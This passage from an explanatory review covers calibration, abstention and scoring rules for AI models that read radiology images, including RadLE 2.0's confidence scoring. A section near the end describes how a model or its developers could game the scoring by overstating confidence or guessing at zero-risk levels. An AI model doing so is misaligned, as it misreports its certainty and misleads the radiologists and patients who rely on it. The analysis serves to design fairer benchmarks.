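Much of the improvement came from discarding questions about abnormalities. On VQA-Med, the filter kept 114 of GPT-4o's 125 answers about the type of scan but only 11 of its 125 answers about abnormalities. Before filtering, GPT-4o had answered 13.6% of the abnormality questions correctly. Changing the mix of question types in this way, without selecting the better answers within each type, would have raised accuracy from 59.0% to about 73%. The filter raised it to 79.0%. So a rule that doesn't use entropy, such as answering fewer questions about abnormalities, could have produced about two-thirds of the gain.

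The results are weaker for diagnosis itself. On the 206 clinical images, the filter kept 126 cases where GPT-4.1's diagnosis was consistent, and 45.2% of those diagnoses were right, compared with 34.5% for all the cases. On the VQA-Med questions about abnormalities, it kept 31 of 125 answers, of which 3 were right, a slightly lower share than before filtering. These numbers are small, but they fit the limitation that Farquhar and colleagues describe. A model that has learned to associate a pattern with the wrong disease will name that disease every time, so its wrong answers pass the filter.

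The same entropy also means different things for different models. At a limit of 0.3, GPT-4o kept 47% of the questions and GPT-4.1 kept 71%, so Wienholt and colleagues recommend setting the limit separately for each model. Comparing the meanings of 15 answers takes 210 comparisons. Wienholt and colleagues put the cost for GPT-4o at about $0.72 per question, most of it for the comparisons, and consider this affordable. However, they used single, preselected slices, and a full CT would cost more.

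### Token probabilities on chest X-rays

Lotfinia and colleagues audited chest X-ray systems, using the token probability of the chosen "yes" or "no" as the confidence. Each system's average confidence was still between 81% and 98% when it was wrong. The expected calibration error was 0.139 for RAD-DINO, the image-only classifier, and between 0.254 and 0.505 for the systems built on language models. RAD-DINO may have done better because its classifier uses logistic regression, a statistical method designed to produce probabilities.

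Some correct answers changed when a black rectangle covered the marked finding. The systems that used the image had been less confident in those answers than in the correct answers that stayed the same. Gemma's average confidence was 97.9% for answers that changed and 99.7% for those that didn't, and Qwen's was 82.3% and 93.5%. This gap would tend to appear even in a model that uses images well, because an answer with a probability of 55% needs only a small shift to change.

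Lotfinia and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.75 for Gemma. This is the chance that Gemma gives "yes" a higher probability on a question whose correct answer is "yes" than on one whose correct answer is "no". A model can score well on this measure and still be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, so the AUROC doesn't show whether its confidence can be trusted.

### What uncertainty can and cannot predict

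In a much broader study, Fazla and colleagues compared eight measures of uncertainty across 12 VLMs, using 1,680 multiple-choice questions. The questions are split equally among eight kinds of medical image, of which only CT, MRI and X-ray belong to radiology. The measures use token probabilities, agreement between ten answers, or both. Most of the models were open, but they also obtained token probabilities for the closed GPT-4.1-Mini.

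The simplest measure, the probability of the chosen letter, was among the best at discrimination for 11 of the 12 models, but its AUROC ranged from 0.49 for Molmo-7B to 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. It was badly calibrated for the medical model MedGemma, with an ECE above 0.5 for both versions tested. GPT-4.1-Mini's discrimination was about average, but its ECE was above 0.39 with every measure.

Larger models were not reliably better. In the Qwen family, the best AUROC rose from 0.66 for the smallest model to 0.72 for the largest, but the lowest ECE worsened from 0.125 to 0.197. Byun and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from larger models or more sophisticated prompts in eight other open models. All eight were overconfident, with accuracy between 43% and 65% and average confidence between 64% and 95%.

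Uncertainty was least informative where models made the most errors, which makes it less useful for catching them. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 69% of the MRI questions right, and its uncertainty was most informative there. It got about a third right on endoscopy images and microscope images of tissue, where no measure reached an AUROC of 0.60 and the ECE was around 0.4. But for Molmo-7B, the probability of the chosen letter was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on the kinds of image where the model was more accurate.

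In the test where "none of the options is correct" replaced the right answer, the models' confidence stayed about the same as their accuracy fell, so they became overconfident by nearly as much as they lost in accuracy. MedGemma-4B's accuracy fell by 31 percentage points, and its ECE rose by 27 to 31 points, depending on the measure. GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy fell by 12 points, and its ECE rose by 12 to 13. A radiologist could easily create the same situation by asking a model to choose between three diagnoses when the patient has a fourth.

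But a model's uncertainty on the original question helped predict which of its correct answers would become wrong when the options changed. In a milder version of the test, Fazla and colleagues added "none of the options is correct" and kept the right answer in the list. The probability that Qwen2.5-VL-72B had given the original letter predicted, with an AUROC of 0.80, which correct answers became wrong. When they removed the right answer, the AUROC fell to 0.65. The results for GPT-4.1-Mini were similar, at 0.77 and 0.63. The researchers don't consider this reliable enough to act on for a single answer. It may be more useful to developers for finding questions on which a model's success depends on the exact wording of the test.

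The study did not check whether doctors could answer all the questions, and models were right less than half the time overall. Some of the apparent overconfidence could therefore come from faulty questions.

### Training models to give better confidence values

Platt scaling can correct the size of a model's confidence scores but not their order. Improving the order requires new information about which answers are likely to be wrong. Byun and colleagues altered the image and compared the model's outputs to score how much an answer depended on the image. Adding this score raised the AUROC by an average of 5 percentage points across their eight models, and by 7 on open questions.

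In *Just how sure are you?*, Carman (2026) trained two open VLMs with a penalty similar to the Brier score, and compared their behaviour with and without the image and with intact and altered text. Calibration error fell by at least 60% and discrimination improved by at least 26%, with no loss of accuracy.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, attempted this for whole reports, where there is no single right answer. They trained a small version of MedGemma to draft the findings of a chest X-ray and then rate its confidence in the draft from 0 to 10. A language model compared each draft with the radiologist's report and gave it a quality score *s* between 0 and 1. With the confidence *p* converted to the same scale, the reward was proportional to:

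*s* × log(*p*) + (1 − *s*) × log(1 − *p*)

The reward follows the logarithmic scoring rule, so it is highest when the model's confidence *p* equals the draft's quality *s*. For a poor draft with a quality of 0.3, a confidence of 0.3 gets a reward of −0.61, while a confidence of 0.9 gets −1.64. The model generates several ratings for the same case, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained only the confidence rating, so that the model wouldn't change how it writes reports.

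After the model trained on 3,000 cases from MIMIC-CXR, its expected calibration error (ECE) for whole reports fell from 0.642 to 0.106. On X-rays from a collection it had not trained on, the error fell from 0.310 to 0.034.

However, a lower ECE is weak evidence of success here, for the reason described above. The drafts had an average quality of 0.25, and the untrained model was extremely overconfident. A model that rated every draft 3 out of 10 would have had an ECE of about 0.05, lower than the trained model's, without any ability to tell good drafts from bad. The correlation between confidence and quality is more informative. It rose from 0.14 to 0.43, so the model did learn something about which drafts were better. A small classifier that takes the model's internal values as input had nearly as high a correlation, 0.37, but it requires access to those values.

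Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a version that rates every sentence, which would help a radiologist more because it shows where to look. Here the ECE fell from 0.438 to 0.239 and the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.63. The sentences with the highest confidence were indeed better:

| Confidence after training | Sentences | Supported by the radiologist's report |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 6,317 | 42% |
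| 6 or higher | 4,634 | 47% |
| 8 or higher | 2,106 | 56% |
| 10 | 53 | 64% |

Before training, the model gave 1,379 sentences the top confidence rating of 10, and the radiologist's report supported 45% of them. The trained model gave a 10 far less often, but about a third of those sentences were still unsupported. Some of the unsupported sentences may describe real findings that the radiologist left out.

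Finally, three raters judged every sentence in 50 of the reports. The correlation between the model's confidence and the raters' average judgment rose from 0.07 before training to 0.27 after. The AUROC for separating reports in which the raters accepted every sentence from the rest rose from 0.49 to 0.61, but with only 50 reports a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. These results don't really support Bani-Harouni and colleagues' description of the model's confidence as "well aligned with clinicians' judgment".

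## Abstention and scores that reward knowing one's limits

A radiologist who can't tell what a scan shows can ask a colleague. A model with trustworthy confidence values could similarly decline the cases it would probably get wrong. Most benchmarks don't reward this, because they give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer.

### Why guessing pays

If a model's best guess about the smoker's CT has a 20% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.2 points on average on a benchmark that reports plain accuracy, while abstaining scores 0. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that when every answer scores 1 or 0 and abstaining scores 0, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

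They call the proof trivial. The main consequence they draw is that a model that guesses when uncertain has an advantage over an otherwise identical one that expresses uncertainty, because companies use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and finished models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions whose name RadLE echoes. Its organisers collect each model's stated confidence and publish a calibration error, but Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for it, ranks the models by accuracy.

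Ranking models by accuracy alone can put a less reliable model first. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. But o4-mini answers nearly everything and gets more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

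Kalai and colleagues also explain where models' wrong answers come from. In early training, a model learns to produce plausible text, but arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday follow no pattern it can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Rare diseases may cause a similar problem in radiology, although the analogy is loose because how a disease looks on CT isn't arbitrary.

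OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that such errors are not inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Abstaining prevents errors only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong, and the chest X-ray systems described earlier were highly confident even in their wrong answers. Changing the scores would give developers a reason to fix this overconfidence, but they would still need to find a way to do it.

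### When an answer is worth the risk

The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors, as some exams do, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points and abstaining scores 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is:

expected score = *p* − *L* × (1 − *p*)

This is above zero only if:

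*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

Take the earlier example of 100 patients with identical-looking lung nodules, 60 of whom have cancer.

| Penalty for an error (*L*) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score for answering "cancer" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

(Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3, which is also the value in their 2026 article.)

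The engineer C. K. Chow worked out this kind of rule in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. A machine should reject a character when its best guess is too likely to be wrong, and the acceptable chance of error depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection. Researchers now call the general approach selective prediction.

A benchmark can achieve the same thing by rewarding abstention. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and an error earns 0, answering still raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. The two versions rank models identically. Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward because it is easier to understand.

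The rule assumes that the test-taker knows *p*, so penalties test calibration as well as knowledge. A model that estimates its chance of being correct at 90% when the true figure is 60% will answer at a penalty of 3 and lose an average of 0.6 points per case.

### Telling the model the rules

Most researchers who penalise models' errors don't tell the models about the penalty, whereas exam candidates know it before they start. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an "open rubric". They tested this on SimpleQA with four models in their 2026 article.

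They also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives the average score per question.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1, with check | Penalty of 1, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
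| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For GPT-5, these scores imply that the check removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. Almost any user would benefit greatly from this, but a company that looked only at accuracy would see a drop from 49% to 42% and might well reject the check.

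All four models also scored higher at a penalty of 1 when the prompt stated the rule, so they do respond to the stakes, but not enough. When the prompt set the equivalent of a penalty of 3 or 9, every model without the check scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always answered "I don't know".

The questions were text-only trivia, so the numbers don't apply to radiology. The check would probably also catch fewer errors there because, like semantic entropy, it misses errors a model makes consistently.

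### Coverage and risk

A benchmark that allows abstention needs to report at least two numbers, coverage and risk. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Neither is enough alone, because a model can have zero risk by answering only its easiest case, or full coverage by answering every case, however poorly.

*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* evaluates a version of LLaVA-Med that the researchers trained further to sort brain MRI images by tumour type. The model made 34 errors on 1,000 test images. A rule based on its uncertainty withheld 18 answers, 12 of which were wrong. Coverage was still 98.2%, and risk (the error rate among the answers given) fell from 3.40% to 2.24%.

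Two-thirds of the answers withheld under the rule were errors, compared with 3.4% of all answers in the set. However, 22 of the 34 errors were not withheld, and the task was fairly easy, with a short list of possible answers. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of medical image questions, cites a much less favourable result from a test of whether models can tell which objects are in a picture. The model had to abstain on more than 80% of the objects to keep false claims below 5%.

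Both results describe one cut-off, whereas a risk-coverage curve shows all of them. Researchers sort the answers by confidence, calculate the risk for the most confident answer alone, then for the top two, and so on until every case is included. If confidence is informative, risk is low at first and rises as coverage grows. If the model abstains at random, the curve is a flat line at the overall error rate, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out.

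The area under this curve summarises it in one number, where lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) shows that it is simply the average risk over all levels of coverage. Suppose a model answers ten cases and gets four wrong. The area then depends on where the four errors fall in the order of confidence:

| Position of the four errors, starting with the most confident answer | Area under the risk-coverage curve | Area with generalised risk |
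|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 and 10 (perfect order) | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 4, 7, 9 and 10 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 1, 7, 9 and 10 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Random order, on average | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Between the second row and the third, one error moves from fourth place to first, and the area almost doubles. The model now looks hardly better than chance, although the order of its other errors is the same. The most confident answer counts so heavily because it is part of the risk at every level of coverage, and at the lowest level it is the only answer. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticises this weighting and proposes the measure in the last column. Generalised risk is the number of wrong answers the model gives divided by the total number of cases, including those where it withholds an answer, so it is the chance that a case leads to an undetected error.

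A confident error is arguably the worst kind in medicine, so it may be right to give it some extra weight. But the extra weight in the standard area is a by-product of how the area is calculated and is not based on harm to patients.

Tied confidence values are another problem. If a model rates its confidence from 0 to 4 and gives 90 of its 120 answers the top rating, nothing determines the order of those 90. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that an existing program ordered tied cases arbitrarily, which adds considerable noise to the area under the curve. With five levels, the curve has at most five real points, and reporting those is safer than reporting the area.

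Areas from different papers may not be comparable either. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that combining the predictions from five rounds of testing can give a quite different area from averaging the areas from each round.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

A hospital might want to use a model only if at most 5% of its answers are wrong. A cut-off chosen from the risk-coverage curve may meet this limit on the test cases only by luck. Conformal methods account for this by using a separate set of cases with known answers, called the calibration set.

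*Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) describes one version for VLMs. It splits a response into single claims, such as "there is fluid around the left lung", and gives each claim a score for how well the image seems to support it. The method then works as follows:

1. Researchers fix a list of possible cut-offs before they look at the calibration cases.
2. For each cut-off, they count the claims above it and the errors among them.
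3. From these counts they calculate an upper limit for the true error rate, which allows for chance.
4. They use the lowest cut-off whose upper limit is still within the target. If none qualifies, the model abstains on everything.

A guarantee of this kind requires many cases. If a hospital wants to be 95% sure that the error rate is at most 5%, it needs at least 59 answers above a single cut-off, all of them correct. With four possible cut-offs it needs 86, because trying several makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. The first RadLE had 50 cases, so even a perfect score on it couldn't have supported such a guarantee.

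*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) extends the approach to errors of different sizes, which suits radiology reports because they are rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. Each report has a risk between 0 and 1, and the user can limit either the marginal deployment risk or the selective deployment risk. The marginal deployment risk is the total risk of the released reports divided by the number of all reports, including those withheld. The selective deployment risk is the same total divided by the number of released reports only.

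Suppose a hospital has 100 AI-written reports and limits the marginal risk to 0.05, for a total risk of 5. It could meet this limit by releasing 50 reports with an average risk of 0.1, or 10 reports with an average risk of 0.5. In the second case, half of the reports that doctors receive may be wrong. A doctor who reads the released reports would care more about the selective risk, which is the average over those reports alone.

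The proof for the marginal risk is short. For each new report, the method uses the calibration cases to compute a number *E*, called an e-value. It is never negative, and Bai and Jin construct it so that the average of *E* × risk is at most 1. With a limit of α, the method releases a report only if *E* is at least 1/α. For a released report, α × *E* is therefore at least 1, so:

risk of a released report ≤ α × *E* × risk

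The right-hand side averages at most α, and withheld reports add no risk, so the marginal risk is also at most α. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works, but the method releases few reports if the model or its confidence values are bad.

Bai and Jin tested this method on 600 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, with reports written by a fairly small VLM. They used 100 cases to tune measures of the model's uncertainty. In each of 100 runs, they randomly split the other 500 into 200 for training a program that predicts a report's risk, 100 for calibration and 200 for testing. To measure the true risk, they used software to extract 14 findings from the AI's report and the radiologist's, then calculated a weighted total of the AI's false and missing findings. Across the runs, the average risk stayed within the chosen limits and the method still released a useful number of reports.

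This shows that the statistics work with only 100 calibration cases. It is weaker evidence of patient safety, because the risk measures disagreement with the radiologist's report, which may be wrong. The guarantee is also an average over many reports, so it can hold overall while the method does badly on a rare disease.

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. A new scanner or a different group of patients breaks that assumption. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, tested four conformal methods on patients from another cohort. The methods should have included the right tumour subtype for 95% of patients, but none did so for more than about 85%, even with a correction for the differences between cohorts. That study used molecular data instead of images,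 but the same problem can occur with scans. A hospital would need to calibrate on its own cases and recalibrate when its equipment or patients change.

### The rules of RadLE 2.0

After the first RadLE, Datta and colleagues at CRASH Lab, a research group at Ashoka University in India, announced that the second would have more cases and finer scoring. RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases. According to The Decoder, the test-taker either gives a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4 or answers "I don't know". A right answer at high confidence earns full points, and a wrong one at high confidence loses as many. "I don't know" scores zero, and the highest possible total is 2,000.

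Datta explains in an interview with ReachMD, a medical broadcaster, that a right answer earns points equal to its confidence level and a wrong answer loses as many, so a pure guess, at level 0, scores nothing either way. By this account the maximum would be 4 × 200 = 800. A total of 2,000 implies 10 points per case, so the lab presumably multiplies every level by 2.5, which would make the levels worth 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 points.

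The lab publishes three results for each test-taker:

- RadLE-C, the confidence-weighted index, is the total just described and the main result.
- RadLE-A, the accuracy index, is the share of right diagnoses across all 200 cases, whatever the confidence.
- RadLE-H, the handover readiness index, combines how reliable the model's own answers are, how many cases it answers, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a human radiologist.

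A different model came first on each index, so the choice of index can decide which model a reader takes to be the best.

In an invented example, model A answers all 200 cases at top confidence and gets 110 right. Model B answers 120 at top confidence, gets 90 right and abstains on the other 80.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 110 | 90 |
| Wrong | 90 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 80 |
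| Accuracy across all cases | 55% | 45% |
| Coverage | 100% | 60% |
| Accuracy on answered cases | 55% | 75% |
| Confidence-weighted score | 1,100 − 900 = 200 | 900 − 300 = 600 |

Model A might be the same model as Model B with abstention switched off. In that case, 20 of its 80 extra answers are right and 60 are wrong. These answers raise its accuracy by 10 percentage points but lower its score on the confidence-weighted index by 400 points. Model B is more helpful to a radiologist who has to check the results, because its answers are more reliable and it identifies 80 cases that need attention.

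### The best strategy under these rules

RadLE 2.0's rule is a great improvement on plain accuracy. But it gives a test-taker no reason to use the middle of the confidence scale. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and its confidence level is worth *g* points, the expected score is:

*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *g* = *g* × (2*p* − 1)

The bracket is positive when *p* is above 50%, so the largest *g* is best, and negative when *p* is below 50%, so risking nothing is best.

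| Chance of being right | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 | Level 0 or "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 60% | +2 | +1.5 | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | +8 | +6 | +4 | +2 | 0 |

A test-taker who wants the most points should therefore claim complete confidence in any answer more likely to be right than wrong. Levels 1 to 3 are never the best choice, though every level has an expected score of zero when the chance of being right is exactly 50%. This is because a right answer gains as many points as a wrong answer loses at the same level. Any other point values for the five levels would have the same effect, as long as gains and losses matched and rose with confidence.

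Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the 200 cases and a 60% chance on the other half. If it reports this honestly, with level 4 for the first half and level 2 for the second, its expected score is 800 + 100 = 900 points. If it reports level 4 for every case, its expected score is 800 + 200 = 1,000. Overstating its confidence therefore gains the model 100 points, but the radiologist can no longer use the reported levels to tell the two groups apart.

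Perhaps few test-takers think this way. A radiologist who reads the scale literally will choose level 2 for a 60% case, and a model that hasn't been told how answers are scored may do the same. These honest answers earn fewer points than bolder ones from test-takers with the same knowledge. Some of the difference between two RadLE-C scores may therefore reflect how readily the test-takers choose the top level.

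### Rules that reward honest confidence

A scoring rule is proper if misstating one's confidence can never improve one's expected score, and strictly proper if any misstatement lowers it. RadLE 2.0's rule is not strictly proper, and it isn't proper at all if the levels stand for different degrees of confidence.

The Brier score, the squared distance between confidence and outcome, is strictly proper. If the true chance is *p* and the test-taker states *c*, the expected Brier score is:

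*p* × (1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*) × *c*² = *p* × (1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)²

The test-taker controls only the last term, which is zero when *c* equals *p*. Lower scores are better. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, stating 60% confidence gives an expected score of 0.24, while stating 100% gives 0.40.

The Brier score alone, however, would be a poor way to rank diagnosticians. Its first term, *p* × (1 − *p*), is largest at 50% and zero at both 0% and 100%. A model that names a clearly wrong diagnosis with 0% confidence would therefore get a perfect score and beat a model that correctly states 50% confidence in its best guess. Weather forecasters don't have this problem because they all forecast the same event, whereas a VLM chooses which diagnosis its confidence refers to.

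One fix is to give a point for a right answer and then subtract the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Reporting honest confidence still maximizes the expected score, which is then *p*² for a diagnosis with probability *p* of being right, so a more probable diagnosis always scores higher on average. A diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.36, and one with a 90% chance has 0.81.

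Tony Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London, developed a simpler system for student exams called certainty-based marking. Students rate their certainty in each answer at one of three levels. At the lowest level, a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0. At the middle level the scores are +2 and −2, and at the highest they are +3 and −6.

| Chance of being right | Level 1 (+1 / 0) | Level 2 (+2 / −2) | Level 3 (+3 / −6) |
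|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | **0.60** | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | **1.00** | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.60 | **2.10** |

Level 1 is the best choice when *p* is below 67%, level 2 when it is between 67% and 80%, and level 3 when it is above 80%. These thresholds are the solutions of *p* = 4*p* − 2 and 4*p* − 2 = 9*p* − 6. The crucial difference from RadLE 2.0 is that the losses grow faster than the gains. Moving from level 2 to level 3 adds one point to the possible gain but four to the possible loss.

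Under certainty-based marking, a wrong answer at level 1 loses no marks, so students should always write something. That is sensible in an exam, where a teacher wants to find out what students half know. But if a model should pass doubtful cases to a radiologist, its scoring needs to favor abstaining over guessing in those cases.

A benchmark could combine the two ideas and keep RadLE 2.0's five levels, its zero for "I don't know" and its maximum of 2,000. These points would do it:

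| Confidence level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | +4 | +7 | +9 | +10 |
| Wrong | 0 | −4 | −11 | −19 | −28 |
| Best choice if the chance of being right is | below 50% | 50–70% | 70–80% | 80–90% | above 90% |

The model with 100 cases at 90% and 100 cases at 60% could now expect 700 points if it answered honestly, claiming level 1 for the 60% cases, but only 100 points if it claimed level 4 for every case.

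The drawback is that a few cases can decide the result. Changing one top-confidence answer from right to wrong lowers the score by 38 points, compared with 20 in RadLE 2.0. If the reference standard is wrong in some cases, a model that confidently gives the true diagnosis would lose many points. Equal gains and losses reduce this problem and are much easier to explain to the radiologists who take the test, which may be reason enough to use them.

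### Who should set the penalty

RadLE 2.0 gives a top-level gain of 10 points for a correct diagnosis and subtracts 10 for a wrong one, so the two cancel out. Kalai and colleagues wrote in 2026 that this kind of scoring is arguably better than plain accuracy but not suitable everywhere.

In principle the penalty should come from the consequences:

*L* = harm of a wrong answer compared with abstaining / benefit of a right answer compared with abstaining

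If a right answer saves a radiologist 5 minutes and a wrong one causes 45 minutes of unnecessary work, *L*, the ratio of harm to benefit, is 9, and the model should answer only when its probability of being right is above 90%. If a wrong answer delays cancer treatment, *L* is far higher. The consequences of abstaining matter too. A hospital with a radiologist on duty loses little when a model declines a case, while a clinic without one may have nobody else to ask.

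A company that sells a model has no good way to know these costs for every user. Kalai and colleagues accept that a penalty based on real harm is impractical for a general benchmark, since it depends on the problem, the application and the users. They would rather have a stated threshold, even an arbitrary one, than a hidden one that developers can't agree on. They also suggest using several thresholds. For Models A and B this would give:

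| Penalty for an error (*L*) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | 900 |
| 1/3 | 800 | 800 |
| 1 | 200 | 600 |
| 3 | −1,600 | 0 |
| 9 | −7,000 | −1,800 |

Model A is better only if an error does less than a third as much harm as a right answer does good, which is hard to imagine for a diagnosis. At a penalty of 9, a hospital would be better off without either model unless Model B became more selective. Publishing the numbers of right, wrong and withheld answers at each confidence level would let each hospital repeat this calculation with its own penalty. That seems better than having the benchmark's designers choose one penalty for everyone.

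A single penalty still treats all wrong diagnoses alike. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) shows how a benchmark could distinguish them by how dangerous they are. Its benchmark, RadSaFE-200, has 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, and each option has labels for danger that don't depend on whether it is correct. In one question the right answer is scimitar syndrome, a birth defect in which a vein from the right lung drains to the wrong place. One of the wrong options is a related birth defect, which is labeled not dangerous because the mistake wouldn't by itself change the patient's treatment. A scoring rule could give a small penalty for this option and a large one for an option that would lead to a harmful operation.

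Open questions like RadLE's make this harder because nobody can label every possible wrong diagnosis in advance. Radiologists would have to judge how dangerous each wrong answer is as they mark it, and they may disagree, as radiologists did when rating errors in CT reports for RadMatch.

### How a model could game the rules

Developers could game RadLE 2.0's scoring even though its cases are private, because they need only the rules. A developer could estimate the model's accuracy on other scans, then instruct it to claim level 4 whenever its confidence is above 50% and say "I don't know" otherwise. This would raise the model's score without any gain in medical skill. A reader could detect it because no answers would use levels 1 to 3.

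A model can also raise its accuracy index by guessing at level 0, where a wrong answer scores zero, just like "I don't know". If Model B replaced its 80 abstentions with level 0 guesses and got 20 of them right, it would keep its 600 points and match Model A's accuracy of 55%. This is harmless if the model also shows the radiologist that it is guessing, but someone who looks only at the accuracy index could no longer tell the cautious model from the reckless one.

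The handover index could discourage such guesses if it counts them as answers. But it is vulnerable to poor weighting of its parts. A model can score well by handing over nearly every case if successful handovers are weighted heavily, and a heavy weight on coverage rewards guessing again.

If the prompt states the scoring rules, a model may learn to abstain when penalties are mentioned but go on guessing when they aren't. Patients who upload a scan to a chatbot don't specify penalties for wrong answers, which is why Kalai and colleagues concede that unstated rules are closer to real use. A careful evaluation would therefore run the same cases twice, once with the rules stated and once with the kind of question a patient would ask, and compare how often the model abstains.

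## Radiologists as the standard of comparison

A score of 600 out of 2,000 on RadLE 2.0 would be excellent if radiologists scored 400 on the same cases and poor if they scored 1,500. To measure how radiologists score, researchers use a reader panel, a group of radiologists or trainees who answer the same questions as the models. Many benchmark developers skip this step or describe it too briefly for others to repeat. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmark reports from a collection for testing VLMs and finds a human baseline in only 49. Of those 49, one gives the time limit for the human readers and another gives their screen resolution.

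### What "expert level" can mean

"Expert level" may refer to the average radiologist, the best one, or several who vote on each answer. The choice can change a model's lead over radiologists by several points. In *ReXVQA* (2025), the large chest X-ray benchmark, three radiologists read 200 randomly chosen cases and scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%. Qwen2.5-VL, one of the VLMs, scored 77.8%, which is 6.9 points above the radiologists' average and 0.5 points above the best radiologist's score.

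| Human standard | Score | Qwen's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest reader | 65.7% | +12.1 |
| Average reader | 70.9% | +6.9 |
| Best reader | 77.3% | +0.5 |
| Majority vote of the three (estimate) | 79.6% | −1.8 |

Qwen is far ahead of the weakest reader, about one question ahead of the best, and slightly behind the vote. The vote's score, in the last row, is a calculation that assumes the three radiologists make their errors independently. They probably find the same cases hard, so a real vote would have scored somewhat lower. MedGemma, at 83.8%, beat all four standards. But a language model trained on ReXVQA's questions also beat the radiologists, because so little of the benchmark requires the image. MedGemma's result is therefore weak evidence of skill with X-rays.

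Radiologists' accuracy also depends on their specialty. *Can metaphyseal variations in the distal femurs and proximal tibias be distinguished* tested radiologists on a small fracture near the knee in young children, which can be a sign of abuse and is easy to confuse with normal variation in growing bone. Paediatric radiologists were right 84% of the time and adult radiologists 75%. A model that scored 80% would therefore do better than the adult radiologists as a group and worse than the paediatric radiologists. Individual scores ranged from 65% to 94%, and one adult radiologist scored higher than two of the four paediatric radiologists.

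Models usually compare better with less experienced doctors than with experts. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, found 17 studies from across medicine that compared generative AI with physicians. Experts were 15.8 percentage points more accurate than the models (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 27.1). Non-experts were only 0.6 points more accurate, but the interval was −14.5 to 15.7, so there could still be a large difference in either direction. Most of the models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date.

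Datta and colleagues used trainees as a second standard when they announced that Gemini 3.0 Pro had scored 51% on the first RadLE, overtaking the trainees' 45%. The trainees' score is in doubt because Datta and colleagues also give them 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on radiographs, and an average can't be lower than all of its parts. If those three figures are right, the trainees scored about 56% overall and Gemini was still behind them.

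Another standard is a pass in a certifying exam, which shows that someone is fit to start practising as a radiologist. Most people would imagine a higher standard when they read "expert". In the old rapid-reporting part of the British exam that Mall and colleagues simulated, candidates had 35 minutes for 30 radiographs, or 70 seconds each, and wrote either "normal" or the main diagnosis.

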